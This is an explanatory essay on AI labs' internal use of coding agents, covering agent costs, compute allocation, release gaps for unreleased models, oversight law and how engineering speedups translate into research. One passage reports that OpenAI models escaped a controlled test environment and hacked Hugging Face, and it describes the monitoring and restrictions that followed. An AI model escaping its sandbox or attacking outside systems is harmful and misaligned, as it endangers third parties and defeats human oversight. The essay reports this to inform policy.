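A software company also keeps its work in code, employs people who can connect an agent to their own tools, and can usually undo a bad change. A new firm built around agents can adopt them even more easily, because it has no old systems to integrate or established routines to disrupt. It has to buy access to models, but it can do that in a few minutes with a credit card.

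Labs aren't the only employers of AI experts either. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traced about 22,000 former students of leading AI scientists into American jobs. The largest technology companies had not hired a disproportionate share of them, and firms that hired them became 8–13% more productive. Knowing how to train a model isn't quite the same as knowing what to delegate to an agent, but a firm with a few such people is unlikely to find agents hard to understand.

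Some software companies do resemble labs in how much of their code AI writes. Snap's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 65% of the company's new code, not far below the 80% or more that Anthropic reported for May. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites the Snap figure, along with a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which agents increased the lines of code written eightfold, the same multiple as at Anthropic. Releases of finished software in that study rose by only 30%. The definitions surely differ, and a chief executive explaining layoffs has a reason to pick a high number, but these figures don't suggest that only labs can write code with agents.

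Narayanan and Kapoor explain the small rise in releases by dividing a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result. Agents have mostly sped up the building. Software has few regulatory barriers, so they expect most other professions to change more slowly. The insurer fits that expectation well, since its staff spend much of their effort on decisions that somebody has to defend.

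Being a software company isn't enough to make agents easy to adopt. The typical technology firm among OpenAI's customers uses AI no more heavily than typical firms in other industries. Weaker evidence comes from the financial technology firm Block, which cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI. A data scientist who quit said that the company had forced AI on everyone with "very limited gains in productivity", but this is the account of one unhappy employee at a company under financial pressure.

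Firms that are willing to reorganise therefore seem to find agents easier to adopt, and firms are much more willing when their work is already in code and mistakes do little harm. Labs are among the willing firms, along with many start-ups and some larger software companies, but those companies lack a lab's control over the model. They can train an openly available model on their own failures, but they usually rent the best ones and have to test their agents again when the supplier replaces a model. A lab's researchers can try the new version while it is still in training and report problems to the people who can change it.

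## Whether labs gain more from agents than other employers do

An employer that could start using agents tomorrow would still have to decide how much to spend on them. The agents used by the median OpenAI researcher would cost an outside customer about $150,000 a year, as much as many companies pay a programmer. According to the incentive argument, a lab can justify that bill and most other employers can't, because a lab gains more when its researchers get more done.

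### Why research is worth so much to a lab

If agents make five of a lab's scarce and expensive researchers 20% more productive, the lab gains the work of a sixth without having to find one. Stix and colleagues imagine a lab going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They suggest that the lab might then gain far more from using its models than from selling them.

Researchers also direct very expensive computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's staff at about 5,300 in September. That is over $2 million of computing power a year for each employee, and since many employees aren't researchers, the figure per researcher must be much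 higher. Most of this money probably goes on experiments and other research. Epoch AI found this pattern at OpenAI and at the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, where the final run that produces a model takes only a small share of R&D computing.

A better model raises the value of nearly everything the lab sells. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run, so an improvement can reach every customer at little extra cost. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, an improvement that raised revenue by 1% would bring in about $680 million a year, enough to buy $150,000 worth of agents for each of 4,500 people.

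Drug companies have a similar incentive, since they also employ scarce scientists who run expensive experiments. R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Pfizer or Eli Lilly, but the drug companies' budgets are still enormous. AI labs are unusual because agents can run most of their experiments, whereas a drug trial needs patients.

Competition may strengthen the incentive. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that automating scarce expertise gives companies advantages too valuable to pass up. Stix and colleagues go further, describing a "winner takes all" market in which the leading lab uses its better AI to extend its lead. Anthropic told investors something similar in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of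 the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems build their own successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

So far, labs that fall behind have been able to catch up. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, when OpenAI's was about $10 billion. That doesn't refute the argument, which is mostly about a future in which AI does nearly all the research. And if a lab's managers believe the argument, it will affect what they spend even if it is wrong.

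### When $600 a day pays for itself

The smallest improvement that justifies the cost of an agent is:

break-even gain = yearly cost of the agents ÷ yearly value of the work they improve

Suppose a researcher costs a lab $1 million a year, a developer at an ordinary company costs $150,000, and each produces work worth exactly what they cost. These salaries and the $5 million of computing power in the last two rows are illustrative. The agent bills are for 250 working days at OpenAI's median of $600 a day and its 90th percentile of $7,000 a day.

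| Case | Cost of agents | Value of the work | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, median bill | $150,000 | $1 million | 15% |
| Developer, median bill | $150,000 | $150,000 | 100% |
| Researcher, agents at a fifth of the price | $30,000 | $1 million | 3% |
| Developer, agents at a fifth of the price | $30,000 | $150,000 | 20% |
| Researcher, 90th-percentile bill | $1.75 million | $1 million | 175% |
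| Researcher directing $5 million of computing power, median bill | $150,000 | $6 million | 2.5% |
| The same researcher, 90th-percentile bill | $1.75 million | $6 million | 29% |

At the full price, the researcher's agents pay for themselves if they raise output by 15%, but the developer's agents have to double output. At a fifth of the price, the developer's agents need to raise output by only 20%, which is much more plausible. Price cuts should therefore make heavy use worthwhile for many more employers outside the labs. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

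The 90th-percentile bill is hard to justify by salary alone, because agents would have to nearly triple the researcher's output. It looks much more reasonable if the researcher also directs $5 million of computing power. But the last two rows apply only if the agents make that computing power more productive. Writing the code for an experiment twice as fast doesn't change what the experiment costs to run. Agents can save computing power, though, by finding bugs before experiments start, and preventing the waste of just 3% of the $5 million would cover the median bill.

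An employer can use agents for much less than $600 a day. R&D World reports that Claude Code bills come to $252 a month per developer, according to the software analytics company Jellyfish. That is about $3,000 a year, which a developer paid $150,000 would cover by producing 2% more. Almost any company with programmers can justify that much, so the value of researchers' work better explains how heavily labs use agents than whether other companies use them at all.

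It may also be only part of the explanation. Suppose that each doubling of spending on agents raises a person's output by the same percentage. The return on an extra dollar is then proportional to the value of the person's work divided by the amount already spent. An employer that keeps spending until the last dollar just pays for itself will spend in proportion to the value of the work, or 6.7 times as much on the researcher as on the developer. But the median OpenAI researcher's agent bill is about 50 times the Jellyfish figure.

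### What a lab's own tokens cost it

A lab can produce tokens for much less than it charges. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If OpenAI's costs are similar, the $600 of tokens its median researcher uses each day costs the company about $90, or $22,500 a year. A million-dollar researcher would have to produce about 2% more to cover that cost. A $150,000 employee at the lab would have to produce 15% more, the same increase the million-dollar researcher would need if the tokens were bought at full price.

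On the same assumption about doublings, a lab that pays 15% of the list price would use 6.7 times as many tokens as a customer whose work was equally valuable. Multiplying this by the factor of 6.7 for the value of the work gives a gap of about 44 times. These numbers are too rough for the close match with 50 to mean much, but they suggest that valuable work and cheap tokens could account for most of the gap without better models.

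A lab loses most of the advantage of cheap tokens when its chips are fully occupied and customers are waiting, because every token a researcher uses is one it could have sold. Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. A dollar's worth of tokens used internally then costs it 15 cents to produce and 66 cents in lost profit, or 81 cents in total. This raises the researcher's break-even from about 2% to 12%.

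Computing capacity does seem to be short. Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand exceeds its available computing power, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes an amended filing in which the company says it used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter. It paid significantly more for this than for comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. When a lab rents extra chips at these prices, the cost of running its researchers' agents is closer to the price of the last chip it rented than to the average price it pays.

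The list price is probably still too high an estimate of what Anthropic gives up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue growth by about $600 million that quarter. Anthropic would have had less reason to cut prices if it could have sold every spare token at the old price. Demand also varies during the day, so agents that run overnight presumably displace fewer customers.

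If demand falls short of the labs' plans, they could run their own agents on idle chips almost for free. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of its $518 billion in computing commitments whether or not customers use the capacity.

A long shortage of computing power would make agents more expensive, but it might still increase the labs' lead. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that as AI improves, the price of computing power should move towards the value of what one more AI worker produces. In spring 2026 an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for about $2 an hour, up 30% in four months, whereas prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year. Todd thinks the price could eventually approach a white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. An agent that cost 25 times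 as much might still be worth having for someone who directs millions of dollars of experiments, but most other employers would have to cut back.

Even at a lab, agent use can't keep growing as fast as it did in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, was recently doubling about once a month. If the median researcher's spending had kept doubling from mid-August, it would have reached $4,800 a day by mid-November, or $1.2 million a year. The same series reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, whereas doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase. At that rate, OpenAI would soon have to choose between running its researchers' agents and using its computing capacity for other things.

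A lab could use freed computing power for more research instead of serving more customers. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model, and within a week the analysed training experiments were using 59% less computing power on Astra-class models. Experiments on other models offset about 85% of that fall. One week may be too short for a company to switch chips to serving customers, but the episode suggests that OpenAI's researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

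### How labs divide their computing power

Anthropic's S-1 has the best recent data on how much computing power a lab gives to customers. Tom's Hardware had to estimate parts of the split because the filing doesn't separate free access to Claude from research and internal use.

| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
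| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between these two periods. Its spending on computing power for paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, while spending on research, training and internal use grew about fivefold. The share going to research, training and internal use therefore rose, even though Anthropic was turning customers away for lack of capacity.

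This is strong evidence that the company thinks research is very valuable. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. If it had moved $1 billion of computing power from research to customers, it might have earned several billion dollars more that half-year, though less than $7 billion, because it would have had to cut prices to sell so much at once. Its managers evidently expected the research to be worth more than that. They may be wrong, and we can't tell from the figures how much of the research computing goes to agents, but the company did choose to do research with computing power it could have sold.

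The split may have changed since June. Anthropic's computing expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, up 329%. That implies about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. The company hasn't published how it divided that spending.

OpenAI's figures are older and rougher. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on running models in 2024, so about 70% went to R&D. For 2025, Epoch AI projected about $9 billion of R&D computing. It also reported that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of computing power for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, of which R&D took a little over half. OpenAI may therefore have been shifting its computing spending towards serving customers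 while Anthropic shifted towards research, but the estimates may not count the same things.

### The case for ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. Their essay is the best-known objection to the idea that research comes first.

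Erdil and Barnett begin with how much R&D has contributed to past growth. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded R&D, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D added about as much again. R&D therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

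The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Automating the work that costs the most would create the most value, and most of that work isn't research. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, 10% more labour would raise US output by about 6%, roughly five times the effect of 10% more R&D.

Companies also don't keep most of the benefit of their research, because competitors copy it and customers get better products. This weakens the incentive argument, since a lab will pay only for the benefits it can keep. *The Epoch Brief* found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only four months behind the best closed ones. *Observer* adds that several models can do most business tasks equally well, so businesses choose the cheapest. But a four-month lead can be worth a lot to a company that takes in $17 billion a quarter, and a lab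 that keeps losing its lead has to do more research to regain it.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. Most of the others involved things like handling tissue samples, using specialised equipment or directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

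This argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for AI labs, where the experiments are programs. The broader point that researchers have to manage long projects and work with other people does apply to AI research. But it concerns automating the whole job, and agents already do much of the labs' work without being able to do all of it.

The essay also questions whether automated AI research would speed up AI progress by much, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. If that's right, the break-even table overstates how much labs gain from agents, particularly in the rows where each researcher directs $5 million of computing power.

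Erdil and Barnett advise labs to develop agents for ordinary office work instead of models that help scientists in fields like biology. Their advice is about which products to sell, so it doesn't settle whether a lab should use its own agents.

### Large value and early adoption

Erdil and Barnett are almost certainly right that most of the money comes from customers outside the labs. If all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees used agents at the rate of the median OpenAI researcher, their use would be worth about $800 million a year at API prices. Anthropic's customers were paying at a rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Even if average use inside the company were five times that median, it would be worth about 6% of what customers pay.

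But those customers include thousands of companies, and each has to decide separately whether to adopt an agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents could bring each of ten million firms $100,000 a year, and could bring one lab $5 billion. The firms would gain $1 trillion in total, 200 times as much as the lab. But if each firm had to spend $300,000 to connect an agent to its systems and retrain its staff, many would wait for the cost to fall, while the lab would start immediately. So a large total gain outside the labs doesn't imply early adoption there, because when each employer adopts agents depends on how much it gains compared with what it has to spend.

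The prospect of revenue does speed up adoption, because a lab that wants to sell to those ten million firms has a reason to reduce the $300,000. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, far too fast for a market in which only the labs were adopting AI. But Observer describes many of Anthropic's business customers as ill-prepared, with a handful of agents and simple uses that older models could already handle.

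Both can be true, because a few customers spend very large amounts. About 250 paid Anthropic at least $10 million each in the year to September 2026, while about 11,900 paid at least $100,000. At the median OpenAI researcher's rate, $10 million would pay for agents for only 67 people, and $100,000 wouldn't pay for one person's. Some of these customers also put Claude into products they sell, so they spend even less on agents for their own employees.

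## Internal use of models the public does not have

A lab's staff can use its unreleased models, which customers can't buy access to at any price. The release gap is the time between a model's first internal use and its availability to the public. For Anthropic's Mythos class of models, the best-documented case of 2026, the gap was about four months.

OpenAI's staff were roughly six months to a year ahead of outside organisations in using Codex, even though those organisations could buy it the whole time. Early access to models therefore can't be the main reason for that lead. Early access could matter more for AI research, because Anthropic seems to have had a better model than any it had released for most of the year.

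### Why staff get a model first

If a lab finishes training a model on a Monday, its engineers could be using it to debug experiments by Tuesday. Customers have to wait while the lab tests the model, builds safeguards against misuse and finds enough chips to run it for everyone.

In January 2025, labs' safety policies concentrated on testing models before public release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Staff could therefore use a model while the tests were still running. METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published that month, compares these tests to crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main danger is to the people who buy the product.

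In 2026, safeguards seem to have caused the longest delays in public release. A lab chose its few thousand employees and can monitor them, but some of its millions of customers will ask the model to break into a hospital's computers. The public version therefore needs classifiers, programs that screen for misuse. They have to stop hackers without blocking security engineers who ask nearly the same questions.

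Limited computing power is a simpler obstacle to public release. Anthropic was already short of it for its paying customers, and running a large new model for all of them takes far more chips than running it for about 5,300 employees.

Labs also have commercial secrets to protect. Once a model is on sale, rivals can measure how good it is and train their own models on its answers. Anthropic guards even its internal codenames. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company gave METR different ones for its unreleased models. But labs earn nothing from customers on a model until it goes on sale, so secrecy probably better explains why they say little about unreleased models than how long they hold them back.

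### The Mythos calendar

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Citing the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic had the model well before the announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article about the company's safety announcements, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June.

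The table combines these dates with later releases and with the unreleased models that METR listed in its November assessment of Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has Mythos and holds it back |
| April | Selected organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, goes on general release |
| July | "Model 2" finishes training |
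| August–September | "Model 3" finishes training |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 comes out |
| September–October | "Model 4" finishes training |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment, with Models 2, 3 and 4 still unreleased |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 come out |

If staff began using Mythos in February, the release gap was 101 to 128 days. For the organisations that got the model in April, it was one to three months.

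Amodei's dates are approximate, and he gave them while defending the company's record. Holding a model back also isn't quite the same as using it internally. Anthropic's staff try research versions of its models during training, so some staff had probably used an early Mythos before February. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so a customer whose security work set them off was still waiting for full access after 9 June.

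A four-month gap before release isn't unusual. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so these two cases are not evidence that release gaps are getting longer.

Internal use of the later models is harder to date because METR lists when each model finished training, but not when staff first used it. Model 2 finished training 97 to 127 days before METR published its assessment, so if staff began using it immediately, its release gap was already at least three months. Models 3 and 4 finished training more recently.

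One of the three models may have gone on sale four days later as Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but the public evidence doesn't show which, if any. The gap between the end of training and release would be about 14 to 19 weeks if it was Model 2, or between nine days and ten weeks if it was Model 4. A lab may also never release a model. METR's list includes one called "Unreleased 2022".

The gap between internal use and release was at least three and a half weeks for OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI was already restricting research on the model on 7 August and began releasing it in September.

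### One unreleased model after another

A four-month gap may not close when customers get the model, because the lab may have the next one by then. Fable 5 was released on 9 June, and Model 2 finished training in July, at most seven and a half weeks later. If Models 2 to 4 were each better than anything on sale, those weeks were the only time between February and early November when the public had access to Anthropic's best finished model. Even then, some customers' requests went to a weaker one.

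Unreleased models make the pace of progress harder to judge from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of improvement. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, as they are in METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed.

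Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. The number is clearly imprecise, but with far more computing power, a lab could do much more with a model than its customers could, even if both got it on the same day. Shortening the delay between internal use and public release therefore wouldn't remove the labs' lead.

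The advantage of early access depends on how much better the unreleased model is than the public one. If the new model fixes 50% of crashed experiments, having it four months early is a small advantage when the public model fixes 45% and a large one when it fixes only 10%. For some work, Mythos was probably closer to the 10% example, judging by how much better it was at speeding up training code than the Claude of a year earlier. Its advantage over the models customers had in early 2026 was smaller than its advantage over that older Claude.

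### Anthropic slows down

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay announcing several changes to how Anthropic builds and releases models. One widens the release gap and another narrows it.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. If staff keep using those models, each week of the pause adds a week to the gap between internal use and public access. Amodei gave no end date, and Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough.

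The other change delays internal use. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in capabilities research, work meant to make later models more powerful. The wait doesn't apply to research on safety, security or alignment. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. If the rule had applied to Mythos, capabilities researchers would have had the model to themselves for 87 to 114 days instead of 101 to 128, a reduction of 11% to 14%.

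The effect is larger if new models arrive often. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training roughly six weeks apart. At that rate, capabilities researchers would spend two weeks in every six without the newest model. They would still have the previous one, which might also be unreleased.

Under the rule, if Anthropic released a model five days after training it, a rival lab could buy access and use it for capabilities research nine days before Anthropic's own researchers could. The pause on general release makes this unlikely for now, but the possibility gives Anthropic a reason to want the same rule for everyone. Amodei has asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

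Tech Trenches doubts that the 14-day rule will have much effect, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work. The objection is fair, since a researcher who uses a new model to find bugs in the training system could be doing either kind.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. It wants to use the delay of at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can presumably start pretraining in January with better methods than it would have had in November and recover most of the lost time.

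Outsiders cannot check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October, which had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, which is not usually true of one in an essay.

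In his October post, Amodei said that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was mostly a lead in the products Anthropic could sell. Its researchers could use Mythos the whole time, so the delay needn't have slowed their research.

### OpenAI's researchers lose access

OpenAI cut back its own researchers' use of its models that summer. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

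OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This was a drastic restriction, since an AI research engineer can't do much of its work without executing code. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume.

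It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post came out, while researchers did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

OpenAI imposed a separate set of restrictions because of its Astra model. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached its safety policy's "Critical" level for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and a significant number of jobs had to stop until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

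Within a week, the Astra-class training experiments that OpenAI analysed were using 59.2% less computing power. Of every 100 units they had used before, they still used about 41, experiments on other models took up 50, and only about 9 were no longer used for either.

The restrictions therefore changed which models OpenAI experimented on much more than they reduced how much it experimented. The research may still have been less useful, because a method that works on an older model may fail on Astra, and the experiments that moved to other models may have been the least important ones.

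The new monitoring is a more lasting burden. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. The company could then run about 17% less agent work on a fixed number of chips.

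Even so, OpenAI reports that the median researcher's agent use reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October, four times the mid-August figure.

The episode also shows how the delay before a model's public release can overstate a lab's advantage. For part of August, OpenAI had Astra but hadn't released it to the public, and many of its own researchers couldn't use it for their work either.

### What the law covers

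When OpenAI slowed Astra's release, it told the US administration voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted by Axios. The two best-known laws on frontier models, California's and the European Union's, only partly cover internal use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses AI developers' internal use of models the public does not have. The law covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those assessments every three months,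 unless they set another reasonable schedule.

The public can't see the summaries because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. So California may have received an assessment of Models 2 to 4 in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic didn't have to publish anything about those models until it released them.

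The EU AI Act attaches most of its duties to placing a model on the market or putting an AI system into service, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. But it requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, which can happen long before release. According to the recitals, which explain how to read the Act, a company's duties for its own model don't apply when it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

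It isn't clear whether an AI research engineer falls under this exception. A lab could argue that an agent debugging its experiments serves no customer, but a regulator could answer that those experiments produce the next Claude or ChatGPT, so the agent is essential to a product. The regulator's argument seems stronger once agents write most of the code, but the Act was not written with that case in mind.

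Kwon and Casper call this problem scope ambiguity in their paper on internal deployment and regulation. They also criticise laws that rely on assessments made at a single point in time, because internal systems keep changing. California's quarterly summaries, for example, could easily be out of date within weeks, since Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. Kwon and Casper's remaining concern is that regulators depend on the companies to tell them what the internal systems are and what they do.

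A company can satisfy the law by writing a separate document for the regulator, without showing how it makes decisions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it. He worries that a less careful company could produce a risk report that meets every requirement but reveals nothing important.

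### What labs have told outsiders

Voluntary reports have revealed more than the law requires, but they have often lagged behind the models. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report's claims therefore don't apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public starting that month. Someone who read the report to find out how risky Anthropic's internal models were could have been reassured by an assessment that didn't cover Mythos Preview.

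The next report came out in August and discussed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

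METR can sometimes examine models before the public has them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public. Except where noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic redacted far more of METR's autumn assessment, which took 11 weeks and ran to about 100 pages before the cuts. The company had also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster.

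AI labs have a reason to keep the details of their training methods secret. If Anthropic had found a way to make reinforcement learning twice as efficient, publishing it would help every competitor and make the risks METR worries about arrive sooner. This argument is much weaker for basic facts, such as whether a more capable model exists.

### Proposals for disclosure

METR's 2025 essay recommended that labs test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, not just before release. It also called for labs to disclose the dangerous abilities they find and how they decide whether to train larger models, and for stronger whistleblower protection. METR compared these measures to the strict security that society demands of people who study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone sells a product based on the work.

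The labs now support some compulsory disclosure. OpenAI wants the law to make labs track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. Amodei's proposals for legislation include risk reports, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in such evaluators. Mowshowitz supports the idea but says neither lab has given them everything an employee would see, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

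Congress could also subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz endorses. Legislators could then read the evidence without giving it to other labs, as long as none of it leaked.

Measuring the release gap would take much less than any of these. For each frontier model, a lab could publish the date most of its research staff got access and the date the public did, along with any long period in which it restricted internal use. It could publish this on release day, when rivals will soon find out how good the model is anyway. For models it never releases, it could publish the first date six months later. Rivals would learn something about how often the lab finishes a model, but nothing about how it trains them.

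## How faster engineering becomes faster research

If an agent writes the code for an experiment in one hour and a researcher would have needed eight, the speedup on that task is eightfold. But the researcher still has to choose the experiment, wait for it to run and make sense of the result, so the uplift, or increase in the researcher's total output, is much smaller. The acceleration of AI progress as a whole is probably smaller still, because progress also depends on computing power.

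Most published figures on agents measure task speed or lines of code. An early lead in adopting agents matters mainly if it changes the pace of AI progress, which depends heavily on how much of the speedup remains after each step from faster engineering to faster research.

### The work that doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

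S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on coding, and agents make coding eight times faster. Coding now takes 2.5 hours instead of 20, but the other work still takes 20 hours. The week's work therefore takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher is 1.78 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 20 hours, so the speedup can never exceed 2.

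Making agents faster therefore helps less than enabling them to do more of the job. If coding became 80 times faster instead of eight, the overall speedup would rise only from 1.78 to 1.98. If agents sped up 90% of the work eightfold, the overall speedup would be 4.7.

In the formula, p is the share of the researcher's time spent coding before the agents arrive. Afterward, coding takes up only 11% of the shortened week, and using 11% for p would give a speedup of just 1.11, missing most of the gain. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, examines how estimates change when economists measure people's time after they start using AI instead of before.

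Anthropic has already run into the problem Amdahl's law describes. As agents produced more code, human code review became a bottleneck, and staff came up with far more new ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Agents' code often needs human review. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

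### Doing more of what has become cheap

People do more of the tasks that become faster, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that their mix of work stays the same. The changing mix makes uplift harder to define. METR (2026) explained the difficulty in a May note with the example of an engineer who writes documents and changes code.

Suppose a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. In ten hours, the engineer writes five documents and makes one code change. Then agents cut the time for a code change to one hour. The engineer still spends half the time on each, and now produces five documents and five code changes. There are at least three ways to calculate the uplift:

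| What to compare | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old work | 10 hours before, 6 hours now | 1.67 |
| Value of the output | √(5 × 5) ÷ √(5 × 1) | 2.24 |
| Time for the new work | 30 hours before, 10 hours now | 3 |

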